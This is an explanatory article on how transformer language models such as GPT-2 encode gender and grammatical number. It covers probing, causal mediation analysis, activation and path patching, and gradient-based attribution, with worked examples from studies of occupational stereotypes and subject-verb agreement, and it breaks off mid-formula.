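# How transformer language models encode and use gender and number: evidence from neuron and activation-patching studies

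## What do gender and number mean here, and where in a transformer could they be stored?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. They learn grammar, and which jobs go with which sex, from their training text rather than from programmed rules, and what they learn is spread over millions or billions of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Gender and number are convenient test cases because the model has to choose between two short words, and a researcher can reverse the choice by changing a single word of the input.

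In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the prompt "The nurse said that". The model assigned "she" a probability of 22.4% as the next word and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. A nurse can be a man, so the model's preference for "she" after "nurse" reflects an association in its training text.

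A verb must agree in number with its subject, so the word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that a model should strongly prefer the correct verb form, whereas a strong preference between "he" and "she" after "the nurse" is a bias.

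### Subject-verb agreement

A third-person present-tense English verb has one form for a singular subject and another for a plural one, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The verb agrees only with the head of the subject, the noun on which the rest of the phrase depends, and any number of words can separate the two. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the term "agreement attractor" for a noun of the opposite number between the head and the verb, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". To get such a sentence right, a model has to detect the number of the head noun, keep that information over the intervening words and work out which noun belongs to which verb, according to *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018).

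Without an attractor, a model could succeed by a much cruder rule, such as agreeing with the latest noun. Attractors are rare in Wikipedia text, where 95% of subject-verb pairs have none and 0.25% have three or more, according to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018). When Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of each sentence, it still chose the wrong number for the verb in fewer than 5% of cases. Their main model, a small LSTM (an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word), erred in 0.83% of all cases but in 17.6% of those with four attractors. Although the model is now outdated, the gap between its two error rates shows why a high average score on ordinary text is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

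Finlayson and colleagues therefore had good reason to build their test sentences for GPT-2 from templates, though the reason they gave was to prevent word pairs familiar from training from helping the model. Their six sentence structures separate distance from interference. In "The father openly and deliberately avoids", the subject and verb are separated by two adverbs, which have no grammatical number, while in "The mother behind the cars approves" a plural noun comes between them.

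### Three things called gender

The word "gender" covers more than one phenomenon in this literature. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes two that occur in English. Factual gender, which linguists call lexical gender, is part of a word's meaning, as "female" is part of the meaning of "sister". Stereotypical gender is a social expectation about a word, such as the link from "nurse" to "she" or from "pilot" to "he", and it can vary between cultures and periods. In the paper's test prompts, "she" can complete both "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", but only "sister" requires it. First names fall in between. Veloso and Schütze count "Mary" as factual but acknowledge that guessing a person's gender from a name can be wrong.

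Occupation words can be gendered by definition or by stereotype, and to different degrees. Vig and colleagues used ratings from crowd workers, who scored each occupation from -1 to 1 separately for definition and stereotype. They left out words gendered by definition, such as "actress", "monk" and "waitress", when averaging the effects they measured.

In a language with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine, whether or not it names a living thing. Articles and adjectives have to match the noun, as in *la mesa roja* ("the red table") and *el libro rojo* ("the red book"). *Persona* ("person") is feminine even when the person is a man. English has no such system. (Vig and colleagues use "grammatical gender" for the choice between "he" and "she", which is not how linguists use the term.) For the study of mechanisms, Spanish grammatical gender is more like English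 number than like the choice of pronoun for "nurse", because an agreement rule determines the correct form.

Most of the experiments measure only "he" and "she". Vig and colleagues also measured "they" and found that its probability after "The … said that" was low for every occupation. In a compressed version of GPT-2, it ranged from 0.2% to 4.2%, while "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%. The probabilities for "they" are hard to interpret because the word can be a gender-neutral singular or a plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may well refer to other people.

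### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and is the smallest of the four standard sizes of GPT-2. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "The nurse said that" becomes four tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, in a learned table and adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

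From here on each token has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. If h is the set of running vectors and ℓ the number of the layer, then, in the notation of Barez and colleagues:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the embedding plus the output of every component. A researcher can therefore examine what each one contributed.

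The term Attn is the sum of the layer's 12 attention heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with each key, divides these scores by a constant, and turns them into positive weights that add up to one. It then uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream of the token that supplied the query. In GPT-2, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

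The term MLP is the feed-forward block (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron). It treats each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

In GPT-2 small, the matrix W₁ maps the 768 numbers to 3,072. The non-linear function σ then pushes most negative values close to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to 768 numbers. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned constants.

After the twelfth layer, the model scores each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary by comparing the last token's vector with a learned vector for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The choice between "she" and "he" therefore comes from the vector at "that", a word that has no gender. Only attention heads carry information from one token to another, so any gender the model associates with "nurse" must pass through at least one head to affect the pronoun. In the same way, the information that "keys"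 is plural must reach the position of "cabinet", which is a singular noun.

"Stored" has two senses. The association between "nurse" and "she" is a lasting part of the model, held in its weights. It may already be present in the embedding of "nurse", or a feed-forward block may add it later. Barez and colleagues describe these blocks as the place where models often retrieve facts, and the attention heads as the parts that route information. The information that the current sentence is about a nurse exists only in the vectors the model computes while processing the prompt. Embeddings are a plausible place to store number, at least. In the LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, the direction along which the noun embeddings varied most corresponded almost perfectly to singular and plural, even though the network had no access to the letters of a word and so could not use the final -s.

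### Two meanings of "neuron"

Researchers in this area use "neuron" for two different objects, so readers comparing papers need to know which one each paper is about.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) defines a neuron as a single dimension of a model's vector for a word. Vig and colleagues use the term the same way, as do Finlayson and colleagues. A clearer name is hidden-state neuron, meaning one coordinate of a token's vector after a given layer. GPT-2 small has 768 of them in each of its 12 layers and another 768 in the embedding layer, which Vig and colleagues count as layer 0, for a total of 13 × 768 = 9,984.

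Veloso and Schütze, like most later authors, use "neuron" to mean a unit inside the feed-forward block, one of the 3,072 numbers that σ outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of these MLP neurons across its 12 layers. One per cent of the neurons is about 369 units by this count, compared with about 100 by the first.

Intervening on an MLP neuron also differs from intervening on a hidden-state neuron. An MLP neuron has its own input weights and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so setting that activation to zero removes exactly one contribution. A hidden-state neuron is a coordinate of the residual stream, where the outputs of many components accumulate, and neighbouring layers share most of what has accumulated there. When Vig and colleagues plotted the effect of each neuron in the compressed GPT-2, they saw vertical stripes where the same coordinate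 had a similar effect in several consecutive layers. Chance alignment explained fewer of these stripes in the higher layers.

Neither count depends on the number of tokens, but each neuron takes a separate value at each token. An experiment therefore also has to choose a token position, and Vig and colleagues chose the word for the occupation. Some later studies use sparse autoencoder features instead of either kind of neuron. These features are directions that an auxiliary network learns to pick out of the model's vectors.

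### Present in the vectors, but in use?

For years the standard way to look for number or gender inside a model was a probe. In the description that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives, a researcher leaves the trained model as it is, collects its internal vectors for many words, and trains a separate classifier to predict some property from them. For number, a linear probe computes

p(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

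where r is the word's vector, θ and b are what the probe learns, and σ here is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained such probes on BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018 that fills in masked words from the context on both sides. Given a noun's vector, from any layer, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about whether the noun was singular or plural.

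BERT does not necessarily rely on this information when it chooses a verb. Belinkov's main objection is that the probe's training never involves the model's own predictions. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's vectors. Hewitt and Liang, whose test Belinkov reviews, gave words random labels and found that probes, especially non-linear ones, could often memorise those too. Belinkov's other example is harder to attribute to a flaw in the probe. He and two colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value throughout and was useless for the task, and probes could still recover the property from the models' vectors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) concludes from the probing literature that the residual stream contains much more information than appears in a model's output.

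Lasri and colleagues went on to test for use. They took the direction θ that a probe had found and subtracted from each vector its component along it:

r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ

They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. If BERT uses this information, erasing it should make BERT worse at choosing between "goes" and "go". Erasing the noun's number did harm agreement, but only when it was done in one of the first eight layers. In later layers, a probe can still tell singular nouns from plural ones almost perfectly, but erasing the difference no longer harms agreement. At the position of the masked verb, erasing number caused harm only after layer 9. By then, the number information seems to have moved to the verb, and agreement no longer seems to depend on what remains at the noun.

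Erasure has weaknesses too, since it can remove too much information or too little. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove that the erased information is unused, because the model may store a second copy elsewhere. Lasri and colleagues partly address the concern about removing too much. They erased from nouns the directions that a probe had learned on verbs, and performance stayed intact, so the procedure does not simply break the model.

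Single neurons show the same mismatch: in one study, the neurons that were best for reading number were not the best for changing it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used three methods to rank the 768 hidden-state neurons in layers of multilingual BERT. One method, based on a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions, picked the best small sets for reading a property. A simpler method ranked neurons by how much their average values differed between, for example, singular and plural words. Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the top neurons towards the opposite value and counted how often the model produced the same word in its other form. For Spanish number in layer 2, this happened in 19% of predictions with 100 neurons from the probe-based ranking and in 35% with 60 neurons from the simpler one, although the two sets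 overlapped.

In experiments of this kind, the researcher changes a value inside the model and then looks at the output. In the nurse example, Vig and colleagues left the prompt as it was, gave a chosen neuron the value it would have had if "nurse" had been "man", and measured how much the odds of "he" against "she" changed.

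## How does patching a neuron or an attention head show what it does?

The experiment on the nurse prompt follows a design from medical statistics called causal mediation analysis. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it acts on the disease too. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin (the mediator). A trial that only compares treated with untreated patients measures both effects together. To separate them, a researcher would need to know how a patient would have done on the drug without the extra aspirin, or on the extra aspirin without the drug.

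Vig and colleagues, who take this example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, apply the same reasoning to a language model. Changing "nurse" to "man" is like giving the drug, a neuron or attention head is like the aspirin, and the model's preference between "he" and "she" is like the patient's health. Drug trials compare averages over groups because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. A model is easier to study because a researcher can run the same sentence through it repeatedly, with and without a change. The researcher can even create combinations that no real text would produce, such as a sentence about a nurse in which one neuron has the value it would have for a man.

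### Total, indirect and direct effects

Let the outcome y be the odds of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype:

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

For "The nurse said that", this is p(he)/p(she). A value below 1 means that the model follows the stereotype. Write y₀ for the odds after the original prompt and y₁ for the odds after the changed prompt. For a unit z, let y₀[z₁] be the odds when the prompt stays as it was but z takes its value from the changed prompt, and y₁[z₀] the odds when the prompt changes but z keeps its original value. The three effects are then:

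total effect: TE = y₁ / y₀ − 1

natural indirect effect: NIE = y₀[z₁] / y₀ − 1

natural direct effect: NDE = y₁[z₀] / y₀ − 1

Vig and colleagues average each of these over many prompts. "Natural" means the unit takes a value it has under one of the two prompts, not a constant the experimenter picked.

With the probabilities from the nurse example, y₀ = 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14 and y₁ = 31.5/2.4 ≈ 13.1, so TE ≈ 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. Changing one word makes the odds of "he" almost 94 times as large. TE measures how much the change affects the model's output, but it does not show which parts of the model produce the effect.

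Suppose a researcher keeps the prompt about a nurse but gives one neuron the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse", and the odds rise from 0.14 to 0.16. The neuron's NIE is then 0.16/0.14 − 1 ≈ 0.143, a rise of 14%. We can conclude that the neuron affects the choice of pronoun in this prompt, and that its response to the change of word pushes the model towards "he". This does not establish that the neuron represents gender, because "nurse" and "man" differ in other ways too. For example, only "nurse" is an occupation.

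The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the invented neuron multiplies the odds by the same factor, 0.16/0.14, in either prompt. If the prompt says "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value, the odds are 13.1 × 0.14/0.16 ≈ 11.46, and NDE ≈ 80.9. The two effects then add up to about 81, while the total effect is 92.6. Vig and colleagues prove that they add up to the total if the unit shifts y by the same amount under both prompts. The invented neuron shifts y by 0.02 under the "nurse" prompt and by 1.64 under the "man" prompt. The condition held approximately for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, in sentences where the total effect was far smaller.

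### The same calculation for verbs

Finlayson and colleagues adapt the method to agreement by putting the wrong verb form over the right one. After a singular subject, y_sg = p(plural verb)/p(singular verb), and after a plural subject y_pl = p(singular verb)/p(plural verb). Swapping "key" for "keys" turns the wrong form into the right one, so the original ratio becomes 1/y_pl. Dividing by y_sg gives

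TE = 1 / (y_sg × y_pl) − 1

Suppose y_sg = 0.05 and y_pl = 0.02. The right form is then 20 times as likely as the wrong one after the singular subject and 50 times as likely after the plural, so TE = 1/(0.05 × 0.02) − 1 = 999. TE is the same whichever subject one starts from.

Because of this symmetry, the TE can be high even when a model has no preference after plural subjects. For example, the values 0.001 and 1 also give a TE of 999. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also report 1/y separately for singular and plural subjects. In GPT-2, they found total effects between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent, compared with values below 250 for gender. They expected such a gap because a model trained to predict real text is directly rewarded for choosing the grammatical form.

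### Ratios or logit differences

Logits are the token scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the conversion, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the vocabulary. In a ratio of two probabilities that sum cancels, so

ln( p(he) / p(she) ) = logit(he) − logit(she)

The odds and the logit difference carry the same information on different scales, but the scale affects how important a unit looks. For the nurse prompt, the total effect is ln(13.1/0.14) ≈ 4.54 logits, and the invented neuron contributes ln(0.16/0.14) ≈ 0.13, or 2.9% of the total. On the odds scale, its NIE of 0.143 is only 0.15% of the total effect of 92.6. The direct effect is 4.41 logits, so the direct and indirect effects now add up to the total.

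Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences because, apart from the normalisation step, each component's contribution to the residual stream adds a certain amount to the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, the natural indirect effects of the single neurons sum to 4.0, while patching all of them at once gives 112.3. Vig and colleagues attribute the gap to synergy between neurons, but part of it would arise without any synergy, because adding to the logit difference multiplies the odds, so many small additions compound.

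Averaging TE over prompts is also a problem, because a single prompt can dominate the mean. Suppose changing the subject moves the odds from 0.5 to 5 in one prompt (TE = 9) and from 0.001 to 1 in another (TE = 999). The mean is 504. If the odds in the first prompt reached 10 instead of 5, the mean would rise only to 509. A neuron that matters only in the second prompt could therefore rank first. In logits, the two original effects are 2.3 and 6.9. Their mean is 4.6, which corresponds to a hundredfold change in the odds, and both prompts visibly influence it.

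When Vig and colleagues put "man" into each of their 17 sentence templates, the odds of "he" against "she" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4. They repeated their analyses with three other measures, including the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one. The sizes of the effects changed, but the broad pattern across components stayed the same.

Raw probabilities have a different weakness. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that this can cause researchers to miss a component. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention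 heads that lower the correct name's logit. In the altered sentences the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that merely damages the model makes all words more equally likely, which lowers the wrong answer's score and can look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately. The difference between "he" and "she" also stays the same if a patch makes the model favour "they" at the expense of both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, would detect this shift, along with many changes unrelated to pronouns.

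Many verbs could follow "The keys on the cabinet", so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measure agreement by adding up the probabilities of all the verbs that agree and subtracting those of the verbs that do not. For the nurse task, which compares only two pronouns, they use the difference between the pronouns' logits.

### Patching in both directions

Computing an NIE is one case of activation patching. In the version that Zhang and Nanda describe, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and stores its internal values, runs it on a corrupted prompt in which a key word is different, and then repeats the corrupted run with one stored clean value in place. If LD is the logit difference between the two answers, the effect of the patch is

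(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the clean answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching a clean value into a corrupted run denoising, and patching a corrupted value into a clean run noising. If "nurse" is the clean prompt and "man" the corrupted one, the NIE uses a noising run and the NDE uses a denoising run. Both directions give 0.13 logits for the invented neuron, but they can give different results in a real model.

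Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds only when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Putting the head's clean output into the corrupted run doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. The head's role is revealed only by noising, which puts its corrupted output into the clean run and breaks the completion.

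The opposite happens when two components do the same job. Suppose two heads each copy the plural number of "keys" to the position of "cabinet", and either head is enough to produce "are". Corrupting one head then changes nothing, while restoring one in a corrupted run brings "are" back. Corrupting a unit (noising) therefore tests whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour, while restoring it (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and a unit can pass either test and fail the other.

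A successful denoising patch shows that restoring a component is sufficient to recover the output. The information passes through that component but may have originated earlier, because the clean value of a late component already includes the results of the earlier components that feed it. In the Nobel example, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but the neuron's clean value depended on the head.

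Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "keys" for "key" can reveal units that respond to number, but not units that signal that a verb is due next, because those behave alike in both runs. The replacement word therefore determines which feature is tested, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several. Some earlier studies added random noise to a word's embedding instead of replacing the word. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a suitable replacement exists. In their test, heads that normally put 58% of their attention on the right name put 26% on one name and 21% on the other when noise was added, so the noise had disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information.

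### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation tests what happens without a unit's contribution, which can be removed in several ways. For example, a hidden-state neuron might have the value 4 at "nurse", 6 at "man" and 5 on average over a large body of text. Patching from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" prompt changes the neuron's value from 4 to 6. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to 5, and resample ablation sets it to its value in some other prompt, perhaps 5.3 at "bridge".

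This neuron may never take the value zero, so if the model performs worse, the cause may be the unusual value rather than lost information about nurses. Zero is a more natural choice for an MLP neuron, since the activation function already leaves many of these neurons close to it. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a unit's contribution and removes only what varies between inputs. But when a researcher replaces many units at once, the combination of averages may not resemble anything the model produces on real text. Veloso and Schütze, who set neurons to zero in their main experiments and to their mean in additional ones, acknowledge this problem for both methods. Resampling uses values that occur on real prompts, but each value also carries unrelated information from its own prompt, so a single draw is weak evidence.

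Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, treat patching and ablation as variants of one operation that differ in which input supplies the replacement value. The two support different conclusions, because patching with "man" changes only what distinguishes the two prompts, whereas ablation removes everything the unit carries. If ablating a neuron makes "she" less likely after "The nurse said that", the model was using that neuron in this sentence, perhaps for gender or perhaps to recognise that a pronoun should come next. If "he" also becomes less likely, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

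### Choosing a group of units

A single neuron rarely has a large effect, so researchers also patch groups. They cannot try every group because GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form more than 700 trillion sets of ten. Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. In top-k selection, they measured each unit alone and took the k units with the largest effects. In greedy selection, they started with the unit that had the largest effect, then repeatedly added the one that most increased the group's joint effect.

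Top-k and greedy selection give different results when the effects of units overlap. Suppose heads A and B each have an effect of 0.5 but carry the same information, while head C has an independent effect of 0.3. Top-k with k = 2 selects A and B, whose joint effect is still 0.5. The greedy method selects A and then C, for a joint effect of 0.8. However, the greedy method fails when two units work only as a pair, because neither raises the effect when added alone.

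Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result if adding a unit never lowers the total and each unit contributes less as the group grows. Vig and colleagues note that effects in a language model meet neither condition. They used both greedy and top-k selection for attention heads but only top-k for neurons, in steps of 96, because the greedy search would have taken too long.

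If patching a small group of units reproduces the effect of patching all units of that kind, as it did with ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, that group is sufficient to produce the effect. Another group might do equally well, and a smaller one might exist.

### Patching a single path

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that reads its output receives the new value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the model as a graph whose edges connect components, and shows that patching a component is equivalent to patching all its outgoing edges together. Path patching changes only some of those edges.

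Path patching is needed when patching an early head A and patching a later feed-forward block B both change the pronoun. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B takes A's contribution as input and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. Patching only the direct route from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only if A affects the output directly.

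The technique comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the "John and Mary" sentences in GPT-2 small. It measures how one head, the sender, influences a later component, the receiver. The researchers first store the model's values on the original and altered prompts. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender's output from the altered prompt. In this run, they hold all other attention heads at their original values to block every route that passes through them, while the model recomputes the feed-forward blocks. They save the receiver's resulting value, insert only that value in a final run on the original prompt, and measure the change in the logit difference.

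Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the idea to any set of paths. Consider a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

G(x) = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change them independently:

G = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether the path through both layers matters, one sets x₃ to the altered input and leaves the other three unchanged. If the output stays the same across a set of prompts, the path is unimportant for those prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that patching whole components measures the natural indirect effect, and that patching paths measures what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

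Path patching can also test an entire proposed circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested one for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Their score was the total probability of the possible end years minus that of the impossible ones. The full model scored 81.7%. When only the proposed circuit received the real start year, and the rest of the model received a sentence with a start year ending in "01", the score was still 72.7%, which is evidence that the circuit is nearly sufficient. When they swapped the two inputs, the score dropped to −36.6%, which is evidence that the circuit is necessary.

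Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov put such results on a common scale, the faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on the original prompts, and b′ is the full model's performance on the altered ones. For the nurse task in GPT-2 small, b is 0.88 logits and b′ is −3.22. A circuit that scored 0.27 would have a faithfulness of 3.49/4.10 ≈ 0.85, just enough to meet their target of 85%. A high score means the circuit reproduces the behaviour on this set of prompts. The circuit may still leave out components that work against the behaviour, and the score doesn't show what each part computes.

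A method called ACDC searches for a circuit automatically by working backwards from the output and patching one edge at a time. As Barez and colleagues describe it, ACDC deletes an edge if the patch changes the chosen measure by less than a fixed threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and then examines the edges that lead into it.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching every edge separately is slow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, even with whole heads and feed-forward blocks as the components. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit states how fast the output changes when the unit changes slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the unit's values on the two prompts gives an approximate effect. In the notation of *How Much Do Circuits Tell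 Us?* (2026), the estimate for a component c is

ê_c = ( a_c(x′) − a_c(x) ) · ∂L(x)/∂a_c

where a_c is the component's output, x and x′ are the original and altered prompts, and L is the quantity of interest. Suppose the invented neuron has the value 4 at "nurse" and 6 at "man", and the gradient of the logit difference is 0.07. The estimate is 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 logits, close to the 0.13 that the patch produced.

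Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges. For an edge from component i to component j, it multiplies the change in i's output by the gradient with respect to j's input. Two forward runs and one backward run yield a score for every edge.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two values. If the function happens to be flat at the original prompt, the gradient there is zero and so is the score, even if the output changes steeply a little further on. Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which parts of an input matter, reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points along the way. Veloso and Schütze apply it to MLP neurons. They raise a neuron from zero to its actual value w̄ in m = 20 steps and compute

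(w̄/m) Σₖ ∂P( (k/m) w̄ ) / ∂w, for k = 1 to m

where P is the probability of the expected word. Because only one neuron changes, the sum approximates P at w̄ minus P at zero. The score is thus an estimate of zero ablation, not of a patch from a counterfactual prompt.

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced, combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching and does use two prompts. Let e and e′ be the embeddings of the original and the altered prompt, aᵢ and a′ᵢ the outputs of component i on each, and vⱼ the input of component j. The score of the edge from i to j is

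(a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L( e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) ) / ∂vⱼ, for k = 1 to m

The expression in the inner brackets is a blend of the two prompts. With m = 5, the first blend is one fifth "nurse" and four fifths "man", and the last is the original "nurse" prompt. Except for the last, the blends don't correspond to any text, but the model can process them because embeddings are vectors. L is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, so a positive score predicts that corrupting the edge would weaken the behaviour.

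The averaging made a large difference for agreement in GPT-2 small. Plain EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On the nurse task, both methods produced circuits with faithfulness above 0.8, but their circuits with fewer than about 500 edges did worse than those from real patching.

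EAP-IG is still better at finding important edges than at estimating their effects. Across the six tasks, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, but its errors on individual edges were not consistently smaller than EAP's. It agreed with real patching better than EAP did mainly on the 50 or so most important edges. A high score is therefore a reason to patch an edge, but the claim that the edge matters should rest on the result of that patch or on a faithfulness test of the whole circuit.

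Veloso and Schütze used the method with m = 5 on two models larger than GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) and Olmo-7B (7 billion). They chose it because it had scored highest on a benchmark for circuit discovery. A newer variant, EAP-GP, follows a different path between the prompts to avoid flat regions. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than EAP-GP in every comparison across two tasks and two models.

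## Which neurons and attention heads carry occupational gender stereotypes?

Vig and colleagues searched for the components behind preferences such as "she" after "nurse" in five sizes of GPT-2, from a compressed version with 82 million parameters to GPT-2 xl with 1.56 billion. In separate experiments, they found the hidden-state neurons with the strongest effects in the earliest layers and the attention heads with the strongest effects in the middle layers, but the experiments used different sentences and intervened at different words.

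### The two experiments

The neuron experiment used 2,873 prompts, made by putting 169 occupations into 17 templates such as "The … whispered that" and "The … was fired because". Every occupation is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so it has one vector per layer to patch. In each changed prompt, "man" replaced a stereotypically female occupation or "woman" replaced a stereotypically male one.

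To study the heads, Vig and colleagues adapted sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two collections that test coreference, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The outcome y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the changed prompt replaces "she" with "he". Vig and colleagues patched only the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, which changes which words a head reads from but not the information at those words.

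Their main results for these sentences come from filtered sets. For each model, they dropped every sentence with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of the rest. In GPT-2 small, 87 of 160 Winobias sentences remained, and the mean effect rose from 0.115 to 0.249. Selecting sentences by their total effect inflates the mean, and would produce a positive mean even from noise.

### What the total effects measure

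The table gives the mean total effects (TE). The last two columns split the results for the occupation templates by stereotype, with Vig and colleagues' labels.

| Model | Layers | Winobias | Winogender | Occupation templates | "Female" | "Male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 distil (compressed) | 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 | 155.3 | 23.5 |
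| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 | 129.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 | 120.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 | 107.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-2 xl | 48 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 | 255.2 | 89.3 |

The first row is a control, an untrained network with the same design as GPT-2 small. On the occupation templates, its effect is about a thousandth of the trained model's, so the effect comes from training. The contrast is much weaker on Winogender, where the effect is 0.05 for the untrained network and 0.10 for the trained one.

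In GPT-2 small, the effect is 129 for "female" occupations and 15 for "male" ones. Vig and colleagues suggest this is because society stereotypes women's occupations more strongly, but their averages cast doubt on the labels. The overall mean of 112.3 is 85% of the way from the "male" mean to the "female" one, so about 85% of the prompts should be in the "female" column. The same calculation gives 81% or 82% for the other four model sizes. But excluding words gendered by definition, their word list has 26 stereotypically female occupations (18%) and 122 stereotypically male ones. The columns may be swapped, or their names may refer to the replacement word, "woman" or "man". In either case, the large effects come from stereotypically male occupations such as "doctor", and the proposed explanation fails.

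A more basic problem is that TE mixes the stereotype with knowledge of gendered words. For a single prompt,

ln(1 + TE) = ln y₁ − ln y₀

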